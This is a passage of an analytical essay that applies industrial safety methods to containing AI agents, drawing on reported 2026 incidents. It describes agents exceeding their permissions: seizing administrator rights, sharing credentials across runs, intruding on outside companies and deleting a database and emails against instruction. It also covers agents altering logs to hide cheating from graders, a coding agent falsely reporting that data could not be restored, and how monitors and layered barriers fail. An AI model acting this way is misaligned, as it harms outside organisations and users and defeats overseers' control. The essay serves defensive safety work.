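If the agent is an operator who errs, the company needs human-factors analysis, the study of how tasks, equipment and working conditions shape what people do. Reason's classification separates errors, in which a plan or its execution goes wrong, from violations, in which someone knowingly breaks a rule. People may break rules out of habit, because their equipment makes the job impossible otherwise, or to do harm, as in sabotage. Leveson adds that breaking a rule is often a reasonable response to workload, and that workers who follow every rule exactly can bring a plant to a halt.

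Much of what happened at OpenAI resembles violations of the second kind. In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and some of these may be impossible. They make up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The longer OpenAI let agents reason, the more likely they were to join the board. A human-factors specialist would remove the impossible tasks, state the limits clearly, and let an agent report without penalty that it cannot finish. These measures take little effort and, judging by the figures, would reduce the pressure on every barrier at once.

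AI agents differ from human operators in what they treat as a reasonable way to do a job. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, observes that the agents pursued their goals in ways a person would not, more than they made mistakes. If a colleague broke through internal security to finish routine work, everyone would call it unreasonable. Managers rely on this shared sense of what is reasonable whenever they leave a rule unwritten, and they cannot assume that an agent has it.

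If the agent is an adversary, the company needs the methods of insider-threat security, which deals with people who misuse access their employer gave them. Security staff give each account only the access it needs, separate the networks, keep records that the insider cannot alter and set traps. This approach does not require anyone to foresee the method an agent will use. OpenAI has moved in this direction since the intrusion and now advises companies to assume that models may attack the controls themselves. Its investigators also found behaviour that looks hostile, with some agents trying to erase or alter their outputs and message logs so that the automatic grader would not notice their cheating.

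The same investigators found little sign that agents had tried to deceive human reviewers, and none of the attempts they saw altered the logs that graders and monitors read. The agents apparently acted to get a good score, not to harm OpenAI. Vetting, dismissal and the threat of prosecution are standard measures against disloyal employees, but they have no obvious equivalent for AI agents. In OpenAI's test, changing the models' written instructions made them largely harmless, which would not usually work on a saboteur. A company that treats such incidents only as attacks will strengthen its defences but may leave the impossible tasks and misdirected rewards in place. OpenAI concluded that the intrusion was as much a failure of alignment (the fit between a model's behaviour and its developers' intentions) as a failure of security.

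STPA-Sec, which William Young developed with Leveson, avoids part of the difficulty by extending her hazard analysis to deliberate acts. Analysts begin with the losses an organisation cannot accept and the system states that could lead to them, rather than with a list of known attackers and techniques, as security analysts often do. They then ask how controls might fail to prevent those states, whether by accident or because someone forges feedback, blocks a command or issues one without authority. For the package server, "an agent has unobserved access to the internet" is the same hazard whether the agent got that access through a fault, a workaround or an attack, so analysts can set a constraint against it without first determining the agent's motives.

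Analysts using STPA-Sec still have to place the agent in their diagram of the control structure, and its place can change. On the morning of 26 June, the agents were the process that OpenAI was trying to control, but by that night they had administrator accounts on the package server and could give it commands. STPA-Sec also does not estimate how persistently an agent will search for a way to gain such control.

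The three answers therefore work better as guides to particular decisions than as general descriptions of the agent. Sandbox designers should plan for an adversary, because underestimating the agent there may harm outsiders. Task writers will learn more from comparing the agent to an operator under pressure. Failure rates are useful for comparing two versions of a model or harness, provided the test conditions are close to those of actual use.

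### Passive holes and an active hazard

An agent that searches for openings also challenges Reason's Swiss cheese model, in which the holes are already there and a hazard passes through if they happen to line up. Larouzee and Le Coze quote Leveson's objection that the model assumes independent barriers and some randomness in how the holes line up. She also calls it another version of Heinrich's dominoes. In medicine, *Hot cheese* notes criticism that the model portrays complex systems as static, and proposes a variant with more realistic layers of defence.

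Hopkins rejects the comparison between Reason's model and a row of dominoes. The fall of the first domino is sufficient to bring down the last, whereas in Reason's model the failure of each barrier is necessary for the accident but not sufficient, and if one barrier fails, the next will normally hold. Hopkins accepts that barriers are often not fully independent, and that the collapse of one sometimes causes the rest to collapse, but he says this is not the fault of the model.

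The package server shows why that concession matters. The agents searched it for weaknesses, most persistently when they could not solve a task, and the same impossible task would have led them to attack any other barrier in their way. They also altered the server. After one agent obtained administrator rights, another used them to create a lasting account, and the message board spread such discoveries to agents in other runs, so many agents could use a hole that one had opened. The server was itself meant as a barrier, but it also gave the agents a way round the control on direct internet connections, and the Swiss cheese model represents that kind of failure poorly.

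Reason replied that his critics expected too much of the model. In a 2006 passage that Larouzee and Le Coze quote, he conceded that no experiment could refute it and said he had never intended it to be scientific in that sense. *A Critique of Pure Reason*, a commentary on a safety website, reports that he regarded it as a "model for communication", and that in a 2008 book he added a mouse gnawing at the cheese to discourage people from taking the picture literally. The version with the mouse is closer to the case of an AI agent, because the holes grow while the hazard is present.

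This is a fair defence of the model as an aid to thinking. The model still prompts an engineer to ask which barriers exist and who weakened them, and an engineer who asks this at OpenAI will quickly find the shared credential. But the defence does not justify counting the slices to infer how unlikely an accident is, because that requires evidence on whether the barriers fail together, which the model does not provide.

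The Swiss cheese model has had mixed results even as a means of communication. Larouzee and Le Coze recount that Thomas Perneger showed the diagram, without any text, to health professionals who were comfortable using it. Most knew that a slice was a barrier and a hole was a failure. Only half understood that the arrow through the holes led to harm, and only 30% recognised an active error as one of the holes. Most agreed that closing a hole would make the system safer, but few chose the answer that proposed adding another barrier.

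## How protective layers are designed and what they are worth together

Several barriers protect better than one only if they don't all fail together. Nuclear engineers have rules for keeping barriers separate, and chemical engineers have a method for calculating how much a set of barriers reduces risk. Both are useful for AI agents, but the calculation can be wrong by a factor of ten or more if the barriers share a weakness.

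### The five nuclear levels

A water-cooled nuclear reactor typically has four physical barriers that confine its radioactive material: the fuel material, the cladding around it, the boundary of the cooling circuit and the containment. INSAG, a group of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), describes the equipment and procedures that protect these barriers as levels of defence in *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996). Engineers began with three levels and now generally use five. The last column of the table lists suggested counterparts for an AI agent.

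| Level | Objective | Means in a nuclear plant | Possible counterpart for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Cautious design, high quality in construction and operation | Solvable tasks, narrow credentials, tested settings |
| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Control and limiting systems, surveillance | Review of risky actions, monitoring |
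| 3 | Control the accidents that designers planned for | Engineered safety features, accident procedures | Sandbox, network rules, automatic stop |
| 4 | Control severe conditions and limit their consequences | Additional measures, accident management | Cutting off a whole group of machines, restoring backups |
| 5 | Limit the harm from a release outside the plant | Off-site emergency response | Warning other organisations, helping them replace credentials |

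If one level fails, the next takes over. INSAG gives priority to prevention, because a plant's performance generally deteriorates once it has left normal operation. Each level should also be independent of the others. A fire, for example, can start an accident and disable the equipment for controlling it, so designers divide the plant into fire zones and keep duplicate safety systems physically apart. Separation does not help if both systems contain the same design error, so INSAG recommends diversity, meaning that the second system does the same job in a different way.

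For a few events, such as the sudden failure of a reactor's pressure vessel, independent levels of defence are not feasible, so designers rely on better materials, regular inspection and larger safety margins. An AI company has a similar problem with the system that controls account permissions, because nearly every other barrier depends on it.

INSAG adds that having several elements of defence does not justify running a plant while one is missing. AI developers often do something similar when they switch off classifiers for a test. They have a good reason, since they can learn little about a model's abilities while classifiers are blocking it. But the nuclear rule would require them to show first that the remaining levels are sufficient.

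AI developers adopted these ideas late. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby, who have experience with critical systems such as aircraft flight control, found no mention of diversity or defence in depth in the company and national AI safety frameworks they had examined. Those frameworks usually proposed adjusting the model itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby compared to a fox guarding the henhouse. They argue that if engineers can give only weak assurance for one component, the system needs another to compensate, such as a simple guard that checks the first one's behaviour.

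### A bow-tie for an agent with shell access

Engineers draw a bow-tie diagram to see which barrier acts against which event. The top event, the moment at which they lose control of the hazard, goes in the middle. Threats that could cause it go on the left and its consequences go on the right. Lines converge from the threats to the top event and spread out to the consequences, in the shape of a bow tie. Engineers place barriers on each line, with preventive ones on the left and those that limit harm on the right, and note what could weaken each barrier.

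Suppose a company has an agent that maintains software. The agent holds a credential for the company's database and has shell access, which lets it run any command its account allows. The top event is that a command outside the agent's task takes effect outside its workspace. Three threats are that the agent misreads a request, that it looks for other ways to finish a task when the permitted ones fail, and that it follows instructions a stranger has hidden in a file. The consequences are a loss of company data or an intrusion into another organisation.

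| Barrier | Side | What it does | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action review | Left | A person or second model checks risky commands before they run | The reviewer makes the same mistake as the agent |
| Least privilege | Left | The credential opens only what the task requires | An old or shared credential |
| Sandbox | Left | Keeps the effects of commands inside the workspace | A service that connects the workspace to other systems |
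| Network control | Right | Keeps an agent that has left the sandbox from reaching outside addresses | An approved service that passes requests on |
| Backups | Right | Restore deleted or altered data | A credential that also allows the agent to delete the copies |

The diagram has five barriers, but no single line passes through all of them. Backups cannot undo an intrusion into another organisation, and controls on outside connections do not protect a database on the company's own network. If the agent's job is to clean up the live database, its credential and the sandbox both have to allow deletions there, so only action review and backups can keep a wrong deletion from causing a permanent loss.

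Engineers can check the last column for common causes. For OpenAI's July evaluations, the package server would have appeared there twice, as a weakness of the sandbox and of network control. The two barriers were separate technologies, but an agent that controlled the package server could bypass both.

### Layer of protection analysis

Layer of protection analysis, or LOPA, follows one line through the bow-tie, from a single threat to a single consequence, and puts numbers on it. The Center for Chemical Process Safety set out the method in a 2001 book. Analysts estimate how often the threat occurs and multiply this by the probability of failure on demand (PFD) of each layer:

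frequency of the consequence = frequency of the threat × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × … × PFDₙ

Suppose a chemical reactor's cooling fails once in ten years, the operator responds wrongly to the alarm 1 time in 10, and the relief valve fails to open 1 time in 100. The reactor will then burst 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times per year, or once in 10,000 years. If the company tolerates only one such accident in 100,000 years, it needs another layer that fails no more than 1 time in 10. Analysts usually round such figures to powers of ten, because the data rarely support more precise figures.

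The multiplication is valid only if each layer is independent, effective and auditable. A layer is independent if neither the original threat nor the failure of another layer disables it, so two alarms that use the same sensor count as one layer. It is effective if it can stop the sequence by itself and in time. It is auditable if tests and records can confirm that it works as often as the analyst assumes. The Center's later guidance also requires control over who can change or switch off the layer.

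People can easily mistake a written instruction for a protective layer. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, so the agent was supposed to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. By Lemkin's account, the agent also told him that he could not restore the data, but the restore function worked.

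The code freeze was not an independent layer of protection. The threat was that the model would not do what people wanted, and the freeze was an instruction that worked only if the same model followed it. No other control stopped the agent from deleting live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation of the development and production databases, which does not depend on the model's output.

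The hundredfold drop in OpenAI's tests with its product instructions and harness suggests that clear instructions are still worth having. An analyst should enter such a result as a lower threat frequency. Listing the same instruction as a layer too would count its effect twice.

### The arithmetic of 10,000 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has published one of the few counts of how often agents go beyond their task. AISI's *Incident Report* covers a July 2026 test of seven models on simulated networks. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI listed 19 such actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found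 no evidence of real-world harm.

This calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. At AISI's rate, 10,000 runs would produce about 820 demands, or occasions when the protective layers have to work. Suppose there are two fully independent layers and each fails 1 time in 100. Both then fail on 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of demands. The expected number of harmful runs is 820 × 0.0001, or about 0.08, which is about one in every 120,000 runs.

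The beta-factor model, which the nuclear engineer Karl Fleming proposed in the 1970s, allows for common causes. It assumes that a share β of each layer's failures comes from a cause that disables both layers at once. If each layer has a probability of failure q, then:

probability that both fail = ((1 − β) × q)² + β × q

With q = 0.01 and β = 10%, the first term is 0.009² = 0.000081 and the second is 0.001. Their sum is about 0.0011, so 820 demands would lead to about 0.9 harmful runs, eleven times as many as with independent layers. The common cause accounts for more than nine-tenths of that figure. The table gives the expected number of harmful runs for other values of β and for a third layer of the same quality, assuming the common cause disables all the layers.

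| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.08 | 0.0008 |
| 1% | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 4.1 | 4.1 |

A third layer is very valuable if it is independent, but with a common-cause share of 10% it hardly changes the result. A developer in that position would do better to find the common cause than to buy another product. For industrial hardware, the international standard IEC 61508 has a checklist for estimating this share, called β, which is generally between about 0.5% and 10%. Nobody has comparable failure records for the barriers around AI agents. INSAG considers common-cause effects and software reliability difficult to quantify even in nuclear plants, so it wants designers to limit their influence from the start.

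The figure of 820 demands is also weak. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the classifiers, and some tasks had faulty instructions that made them appear unsolvable within the rules. The rate also varied by model. The ten runs comprised nine of the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The 44 runs with other models produced no such action. At these rates, 10,000 runs would produce roughly 2,100 demands with Mythos 5 and 290 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

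Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports an even lower rate. The company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six with unauthorised access to real organisations, or less than one in 10,000. Anthropic counted only successful intrusions, while AISI also counted attempts, so the two rates measure different things. Still, they differ by a factor of almost 2,000, and an analyst who applied a rate from one set-up to another could make a larger error than any in the table.

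### Agents that search and share

In layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a layer either works or fails when a demand is placed on it. If a relief valve opens, the accident sequence ends. But an agent whose command is refused can try another, and a second agent may be trying something different at the same time. The layer's failure rate for one attempt may therefore be a poor guide to what happens over a whole evaluation.

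Suppose that a barrier has a gap and that each of 1,200 agents, about the number on the main message board in July, has a 0.1% chance of finding it. The chance that at least one agent finds it is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70

Only the agent that finds a gap in the barrier can use it, unless the agents can communicate. Once that agent posts its discovery, the barrier no longer stops any of them.

Sharing matters even more when a second barrier has an equally obscure gap. Without communication, a single agent would have to find both gaps. Each agent has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, so the chance that at least one of the 1,200 succeeds is about 0.1%. With communication, one agent can find the first gap and another the second, which raises the chance of getting past both barriers to 0.70 × 0.70, or about 49%. The barriers are equally good in both cases, and their gaps are unrelated.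 These figures, too, are only illustrative, because real agents are often copies of one model and tend to search in the same places.

Separation between runs is therefore one of the most valuable layers, but it is difficult to maintain if agents have anywhere to leave information. AISI used virtual machines to keep its agents away from its own systems, and none of them tried to break out. But it had also given them internet access so they could download tools, and this let agents in separate runs cooperate. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing website, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left.

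In July, the agents got past barriers one after another over several days, keeping the credentials and accounts they gained along the way. OpenAI's technical report is too optimistic about these events when it argues that a group of agents facing multiple independent controls has to get round all of them simultaneously. Independent layers make each step a separate problem, but defenders have to reset environments and replace credentials to make agents start again after a failed attempt.

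### Shared causes in real tests

At OpenAI, the shared credential for the package server was a common cause of failure. Once agents used it to gain administrator rights, the separation between runs, the access rights on the server and the control of internet access all depended on the same compromised machine. In the beta-factor model, β for these barriers was probably close to 100%.

In other cases the shared cause was a supplier. Several AI developers use Irregular, an Israeli start-up, to test their models' cybersecurity abilities. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May during one of Irregular's tests. The test environment had internet access when it should not have. Google says Gemini stopped in each case once it recognised that the company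 was real.

Meta had disclosed a similar breach in August. A company spokesperson quoted by Willison attributed the model's internet access to "a misconfiguration by Irregular". A letter from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) names the model as Muse Spark 1.1, although the AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* notes that Meta had not publicly confirmed this. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Irregular described the problem at Google as the same one that had affected other developers and said it had resolved all known issues.

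The Irish Times also connects Irregular with the Hugging Face intrusion, but OpenAI describes that as an internal evaluation. Even without that case, those at Google, Meta and Anthropic show the problem with sharing an outside tester. Developers hire outside testers partly to get a check that does not depend on their own staff, but if they all hire the same one, an error in its settings can affect companies that have no other connection.

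Anthropic has given the fullest account of how such an error went unnoticed. It told the model that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the machines did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The earliest intrusions date from April, and neither company knew about the connection until Anthropic reviewed its records in late July. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular stressed that this was not a "sandbox escape", which is correct only because the boundary that should have kept the models off the internet was missing.

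The same false belief weakened a second safeguard, the model's own judgement. Because the instructions ruled out internet access, the models assumed the real systems they found were part of the exercise. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the systems of a company with the same name as the fictional target, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In each run it eventually recognised that the system was real, but this did not make it stop. Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had considered that it might be on the real internet, but wrongly concluded that it was not. A newer research model stopped, but only after it had compromised a company's application.

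Network isolation and the model's training both depended on the unchecked assumption that there was no internet access, though an analyst might have counted them as two layers, one technical and one behavioural. Anthropic now thinks that validating all access paths before the tests would have helped reveal the problem earlier. The organisations' own defences added little protection, since the two organisations Anthropic could reach had not noticed the intrusions.

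### One model checking another

Many developers use a second AI model to review an agent's actions. This review is cheap and fast enough to cover every command, but it is a separate layer only if the reviewer detects the mistakes that the agent misses.

Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models on two public sets of test results and a CV-screening task. On one of the public sets, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree about 33% of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even across companies.

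In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) developed a measure of similarity between models that corrects for how often two good models agree simply because both are right. Models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. The errors of different models also became more similar as the models became more capable. A company that replaces its reviewer with a newer model may therefore get a better reviewer that is less independent of the model it checks.

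These measurements do not give a value for β, because β depends on how often two models err on the same case, and the 60% describes only which wrong answer they give once both have erred. Answering exam questions and assessing CVs also differ greatly from reviewing shell commands. But a developer who multiplies two language models' failure rates is assuming that β is near zero, and these results give no reason to assume that.

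In preliminary experiments on records of the July intrusion, OpenAI found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This is encouraging because the actions were real and the reviewer used technology similar to that of the agents. However, OpenAI had not used the reviewer during those runs, so the agents were not trying to get past it. It may perform worse against agents that can adapt to its refusals.

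A developer can make a model reviewer more independent by showing it the proposed command and the agent's permissions but not the agent's justification, so that it does not simply accept the agent's reasoning. A simple guard of the kind Bloomfield and Rushby describe could also refuse any command that deletes more than a fixed number of records. Such a rule will block some legitimate work, but it cannot misread a request the way a language model can. A human reviewer is worth the delay for actions that are rare and irreversible.

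### What layers achieve against a capable agent

Some researchers doubt that better containment can keep up with the agents. Cotra, one of the investigators from METR, said in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle". She argues that agents will be much more capable in six months and, if their motives stay the same, will try their hardest to find holes. She wants developers and governments to work on training and common standards so that models are no longer motivated to cheat.

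If each agent's chance of finding the gap rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, the chance that at least one of 1,200 agents finds it rises from about 70% to over 99%. No realistic number of additional layers of similar quality will make up for several such increases.

However, a barrier can be useful even if an agent eventually gets past it. In AISI's test, restrictions on GitHub led an agent to route its traffic through an anonymity network, which was easier to notice. The unusual traffic set off a security alert, and within an hour AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. At OpenAI, more than three days passed between the agents' return to the internet on 8 July and the first disclosure of Hugging Face's credentials. Defenders can use such a delay only if an alarm reaches someone who can stop the run.

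Layers also remain effective against ordinary mistakes, because an agent that misreads a request does not search for gaps or tell other agents about them. Separate databases and a tested backup would prevent most of the damage in a case like Replit's, even with a much more capable model. These measures are worth having even though they cannot contain a determined group of agents.

OpenAI is redesigning its layers mainly to make them more independent. Risky code must run in virtual-machine sandboxes, with separate network controls at the sandbox and at the cluster around it. Technical controls block high-risk runs from reaching the internet, even indirectly through another service. These runs may use only a service that holds stored copies of web pages. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still reach. Further controls should prevent a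 compromised service from changing its own network boundaries.

The last two measures respond most directly to the package server's role in July. The two network layers would also have made the agents' task harder, because control of a sandbox should no longer give access to the internet. But both layers could still fail from a single cause. If one administrator account can change the rules at both, an agent that obtains the account can get past both. Both could also fail if staff generate the two sets of rules from one file that contains an error.

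### Testing for independence

Engineers can begin by listing what each layer depends on: its credentials, administrators, software, host machine, supplier and underlying assumptions. Anything that appears under two layers is a possible common cause of failure. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) presents a similar method, which identifies what could challenge each safety function across the five levels of defence and the mechanisms behind those challenges. For AI evaluations, the list should include statements in the prompt, such as "There is no internet access", because they are assumptions that someone has to check.

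The check can be a small program that runs inside the sandbox before each evaluation and tries to contact an outside address by every available route. The evaluation starts only if all the attempts fail. This would probably have revealed the open connection in Irregular's environment before the models found it. Checking only when engineers first build the environment is not enough, because settings change.

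A harder test is to assume that one layer has already failed. For instance, engineers give a test agent full control of the package server and see whether it can reach the internet or another run. They then restore the server and repeat the test on the sandbox, the reviewer and the monitoring system. If losing one layer also opens another, the two are not independent. OpenAI says its new design accounts for the possibility that a single run, service or machine is compromised, and this test would show whether it does.

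When layers fail often enough for the failures to be counted, engineers can also measure the dependence between layers by collecting attempts that got past the first layer and running them against the second. In the earlier example, the second layer fails 1 time in 100 overall. It should miss about 1 in 100 of the collected attempts if the layers are independent, and about 11 in 100 if the common-cause share is 10%. A developer can see that difference with a few hundred collected attempts. Showing directly that both layers fail together in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases would take about 30,000 trials without a joint failure, at the usual 95% confidence level.

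Test agents should also have time to try repeatedly and permission to share what they find, as real agents do, and some of their tasks should be impossible. A test that stops after each agent's first attempt will miss the kind of search that occurred in July. OpenAI plans to run such tests continuously with its own models. These models can cover far more combinations than a human team, but they may overlook the same gaps as the models that designed or reviewed the defences, so some testers should be people or models from another developer.

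Such tests can prove that two layers are dependent, but they can support a claim of independence only for the agents and settings tested. A relief valve handles the same steam a year after its test, but the barriers around an AI agent may have to contain a more capable model within months. A failure rate measured with the old model is then out of date, even if nobody has changed the barriers.

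## Detecting and stopping an agent in time

A barrier that only delays an agent is worth having if somebody stops the agent during the delay. Engineers in the chemical industry calculate in advance how much time people will have to act, and they install automatic equipment where people would be too slow. The same calculation works for an AI agent, although it is harder to define what counts as stopping one.

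### Process safety time

The process safety time is the interval between a failure and the harmful event that follows if no safety function intervenes. EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, adds in *Process Safety Time* that protection should be fast enough even under worst-case conditions. Nobody can respond to a failure until an instrument has detected it, so *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the refining magazine PTQ, separates the full interval from the shorter one that begins when a measurement reaches the point at which protection acts.

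For an alarm, Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimate the shorter interval like this:

time available = (value at which harm occurs − value at which the alarm sounds) ÷ rate of change

One of Akintoye and Harrow's cases is a compressor in a chemical plant. The gas normally leaves it at 62 °C, the alarm sounds at 80 °C, and the design limit is 120 °C. If the temperature rose by 4 °C a minute, the operators would have ten minutes after the alarm to detect the problem, understand it, decide what to do and do it. Akintoye and Harrow cite industry guidance that operators need at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond to a safety alarm. All three cases they simulated left far less time than that, so they concluded that an alarm could not count as a layer of protection in any of them.

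The margin can also shrink over the years. In *Specifying SIF Response Time*, Dearden warns that automatic safety functions may slow down in service, for example when deposits build up on a valve, and says designers should allow for this from the start. With AI agents, the hazard itself is likely to speed up, because a newer model may need minutes for something that took its predecessor hours.

### Alarms that people can act on

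Every alarm should have a defined response and leave operators enough time to carry it out, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?* by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. One of HSE's examples is the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, lightning had upset the plant, and for hours afterwards an alarm sounded every two or three seconds. Several operators failed to notice liquid building up in a vessel. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms. IChemE, the professional body of chemical engineers, gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an alarm flood, a rate too high for an operator to manage. The rate in those 11 minutes was about 25 times that threshold.

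Engineers try to prevent alarm floods by removing alarms that need no action and ranking the rest. Akintoye and Harrow rank alarms by the severity of the consequences and the time available to respond. HSE recommends that a safety alarm look different from other alarms and stay in view while it is active. It also recommends that operators have a written response to the alarm that is "simple, obvious and invariant". In *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, HSE expects additional training, testing and maintenance if a company relies on an alarm to prevent a major accident.

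Even then, people are a weak layer. HSE usually assumes that, in a well-designed system, an operator fails to take the correct action 1 time in 10. Exceptional care may reduce this to 1 in 100.

### Trips and the authority to stop

If people are too slow or unreliable, engineers install a trip, a device that detects when a process has left its safe limits and shuts it down or otherwise makes it safe. An interlock acts earlier, by blocking actions that could create a hazard. In the bookseller's database, the rule that blocked large deletions was an interlock. A trip for the same agent might suspend its credential after it deleted 50 records in a minute.

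A trip, or automatic shutdown, needs its own sensor and regular tests. At the Buncefield oil depot in England, a faulty level gauge kept an alarm from sounding as a tank filled. A separate switch should then have shut off the flow, but it failed too, and the tank overflowed, leading to an explosion. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) advises against trips that reset themselves unless there is a good reason for that design. Computing clusters often restart failed jobs automatically, so a scheduler could undo an AI agent's shutdown within seconds.

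When the decision to stop an agent is left to people, they need to know beforehand who may make it. For US plants with dangerous chemicals, eCFR's *§ 68.69 Operating procedures* requires written procedures that state the conditions for an emergency shutdown and assign responsibility for it to qualified operators. When those conditions arise, an operator does not have to persuade a manager that the loss of production is justified.

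### The clock in July 2026

After the intrusion, OpenAI set two time limits. Its chain-of-thought monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. Staff are on call day and night for the most severe alerts, and they are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If both steps take the full time, the pause comes an hour after detection.

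On 11 July, the first disclosure from a Hugging Face worker came at 04:38, and the credentials were posted on the message board 26 minutes later, at 05:04. The new limits would have allowed the notification to arrive as late as 05:08 and the pause as late as 05:38, both after the posting. Reliably preventing the sharing would have required an automatic trip or a much faster team.

The later spread through Hugging Face's systems was slow enough for people to stop, taking just under 13 hours from the first command at 16:07. A pause at 17:07 would have come before the agents took the key to Hugging Face's internal network at 20:18. If the disclosure at 04:38 had set off the alarm, the pause would have come more than ten hours before the first command.

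This result depends on the pause covering all the agents, since others had already reproduced the first one's method. OpenAI is developing tools to halt runs across the company by agent type or task. Hugging Face would also have had to replace the credentials, because they would have kept working after the agents stopped. OpenAI would therefore have needed to warn Hugging Face as quickly as it stopped its own runs.

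Developers can gain more time by setting the alarm earlier in the sequence. The table shows how long before the disclosure each of four earlier events happened.

| Event that could have set off an alarm | Time (UTC) | Time left before the disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet again | 8 July, 00:06 | 76 h 32 min |
| First message on the rebuilt server | 8 July, 16:01 | 60 h 37 min |
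| An agent posts 14 working user tokens | 10 July, 09:41 | 18 h 57 min |
| An agent prepares the dataset used against the worker | 11 July, 03:12 | 1 h 26 min |

An hour would have been enough in every case, though only just in the last. The first event would also have been the easiest to judge, because a run that connects to the open internet when it shouldn't clearly breaks a rule, whereas recognising a harmful dataset requires someone to understand what the agent is doing.

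On 19 July, OpenAI took five and a half hours after the alert to stop the first runs, much longer than its new limits allow. A pause within an hour would have come 1 hour 40 minutes before agents read the 956 secrets. The UK's AI Security Institute had ended all its runs within an hour of the alert in its own July test, so the target is realistic.

### The alert of 27 June

OpenAI had a much earlier chance to stop agents from misusing its package server. *Plug the Holes in the Swiss Cheese Model* (Stauffer, Sands and Strobhar, 2017) divides the response to an alarm into three steps: the operator detects the deviation, works out what it means and corrects it. The response on 27 June broke down between working out what the deviation meant and correcting it.

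Detection worked, and the responders' diagnosis was largely right. They recognised that agents were exchanging messages and reaching other machines through the package server, but they did not realise that agents had held administrator rights on it since the previous evening. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the run could continue.

OpenAI does not give their reasons. Agents in a cybersecurity test are supposed to attack software, so a scan may have looked like part of the exercise. A written stop condition would have made the decision easier. For example, it could have required staff to pause any run in which an agent contacted a machine other than its assigned target. OpenAI is now drafting such conditions. Its examples include attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between runs, and the responders had seen evidence of both.

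The leaders in charge of detection and response also did not learn what the responders knew about the message board, at least not in a form that made its importance clear. Rebuilding the server a week later did not prevent agents from finding a new way to exchange messages.

Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the intrusion, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to later runs and used a different flaw, and their model had already been trained while the earlier board was open. But a full investigation would probably have uncovered the administrator accounts eight days sooner and added the message board to the list of things to fix. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, claims more than OpenAI, which says only that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

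OpenAI's new rule would have changed the decision if it had applied to this alert. The rule stops the activity unless someone can show that the alarm is false, whereas in June the run continued unless someone saw a reason to stop it. On 27 June the responders had shown that the alarm was real. But as written, the rule covers only alerts from chain-of-thought monitors, and the June alert came from a network security tool. Applying the same default to both kinds of alert would improve safety more.

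### A monitor tested in hindsight

OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. If so, staff would have had ample time to act, even if they responded as slowly as the new limits allow.

OpenAI ran this test itself, after the incident. It improved its searches for such behaviour once it knew what the agents had done, an advantage the monitor will not have with the next unfamiliar case. OpenAI has not published how many harmless runs the same settings would have flagged. If the monitor had paged staff hundreds of times a day, they might have missed its alerts about the July agents. Wijk and colleagues could not check the claim because OpenAI's planned remedies were outside the scope of their investigation. The monitor also depends on agents continuing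 to write out what they intend.

Paging the security team is only the first part of a response, and staff had been alerted on 27 June too. A more convincing test would mix cases that the monitor's developers had not seen with ordinary runs, and measure the time until the last agent stopped.

### Stop messages to an email agent

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, could not use her phone to stop OpenClaw, an AI agent running on her Mac mini. She had connected it to her email. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) quotes her instruction to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had done well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but in her main inbox it deleted more than 200 emails without asking.

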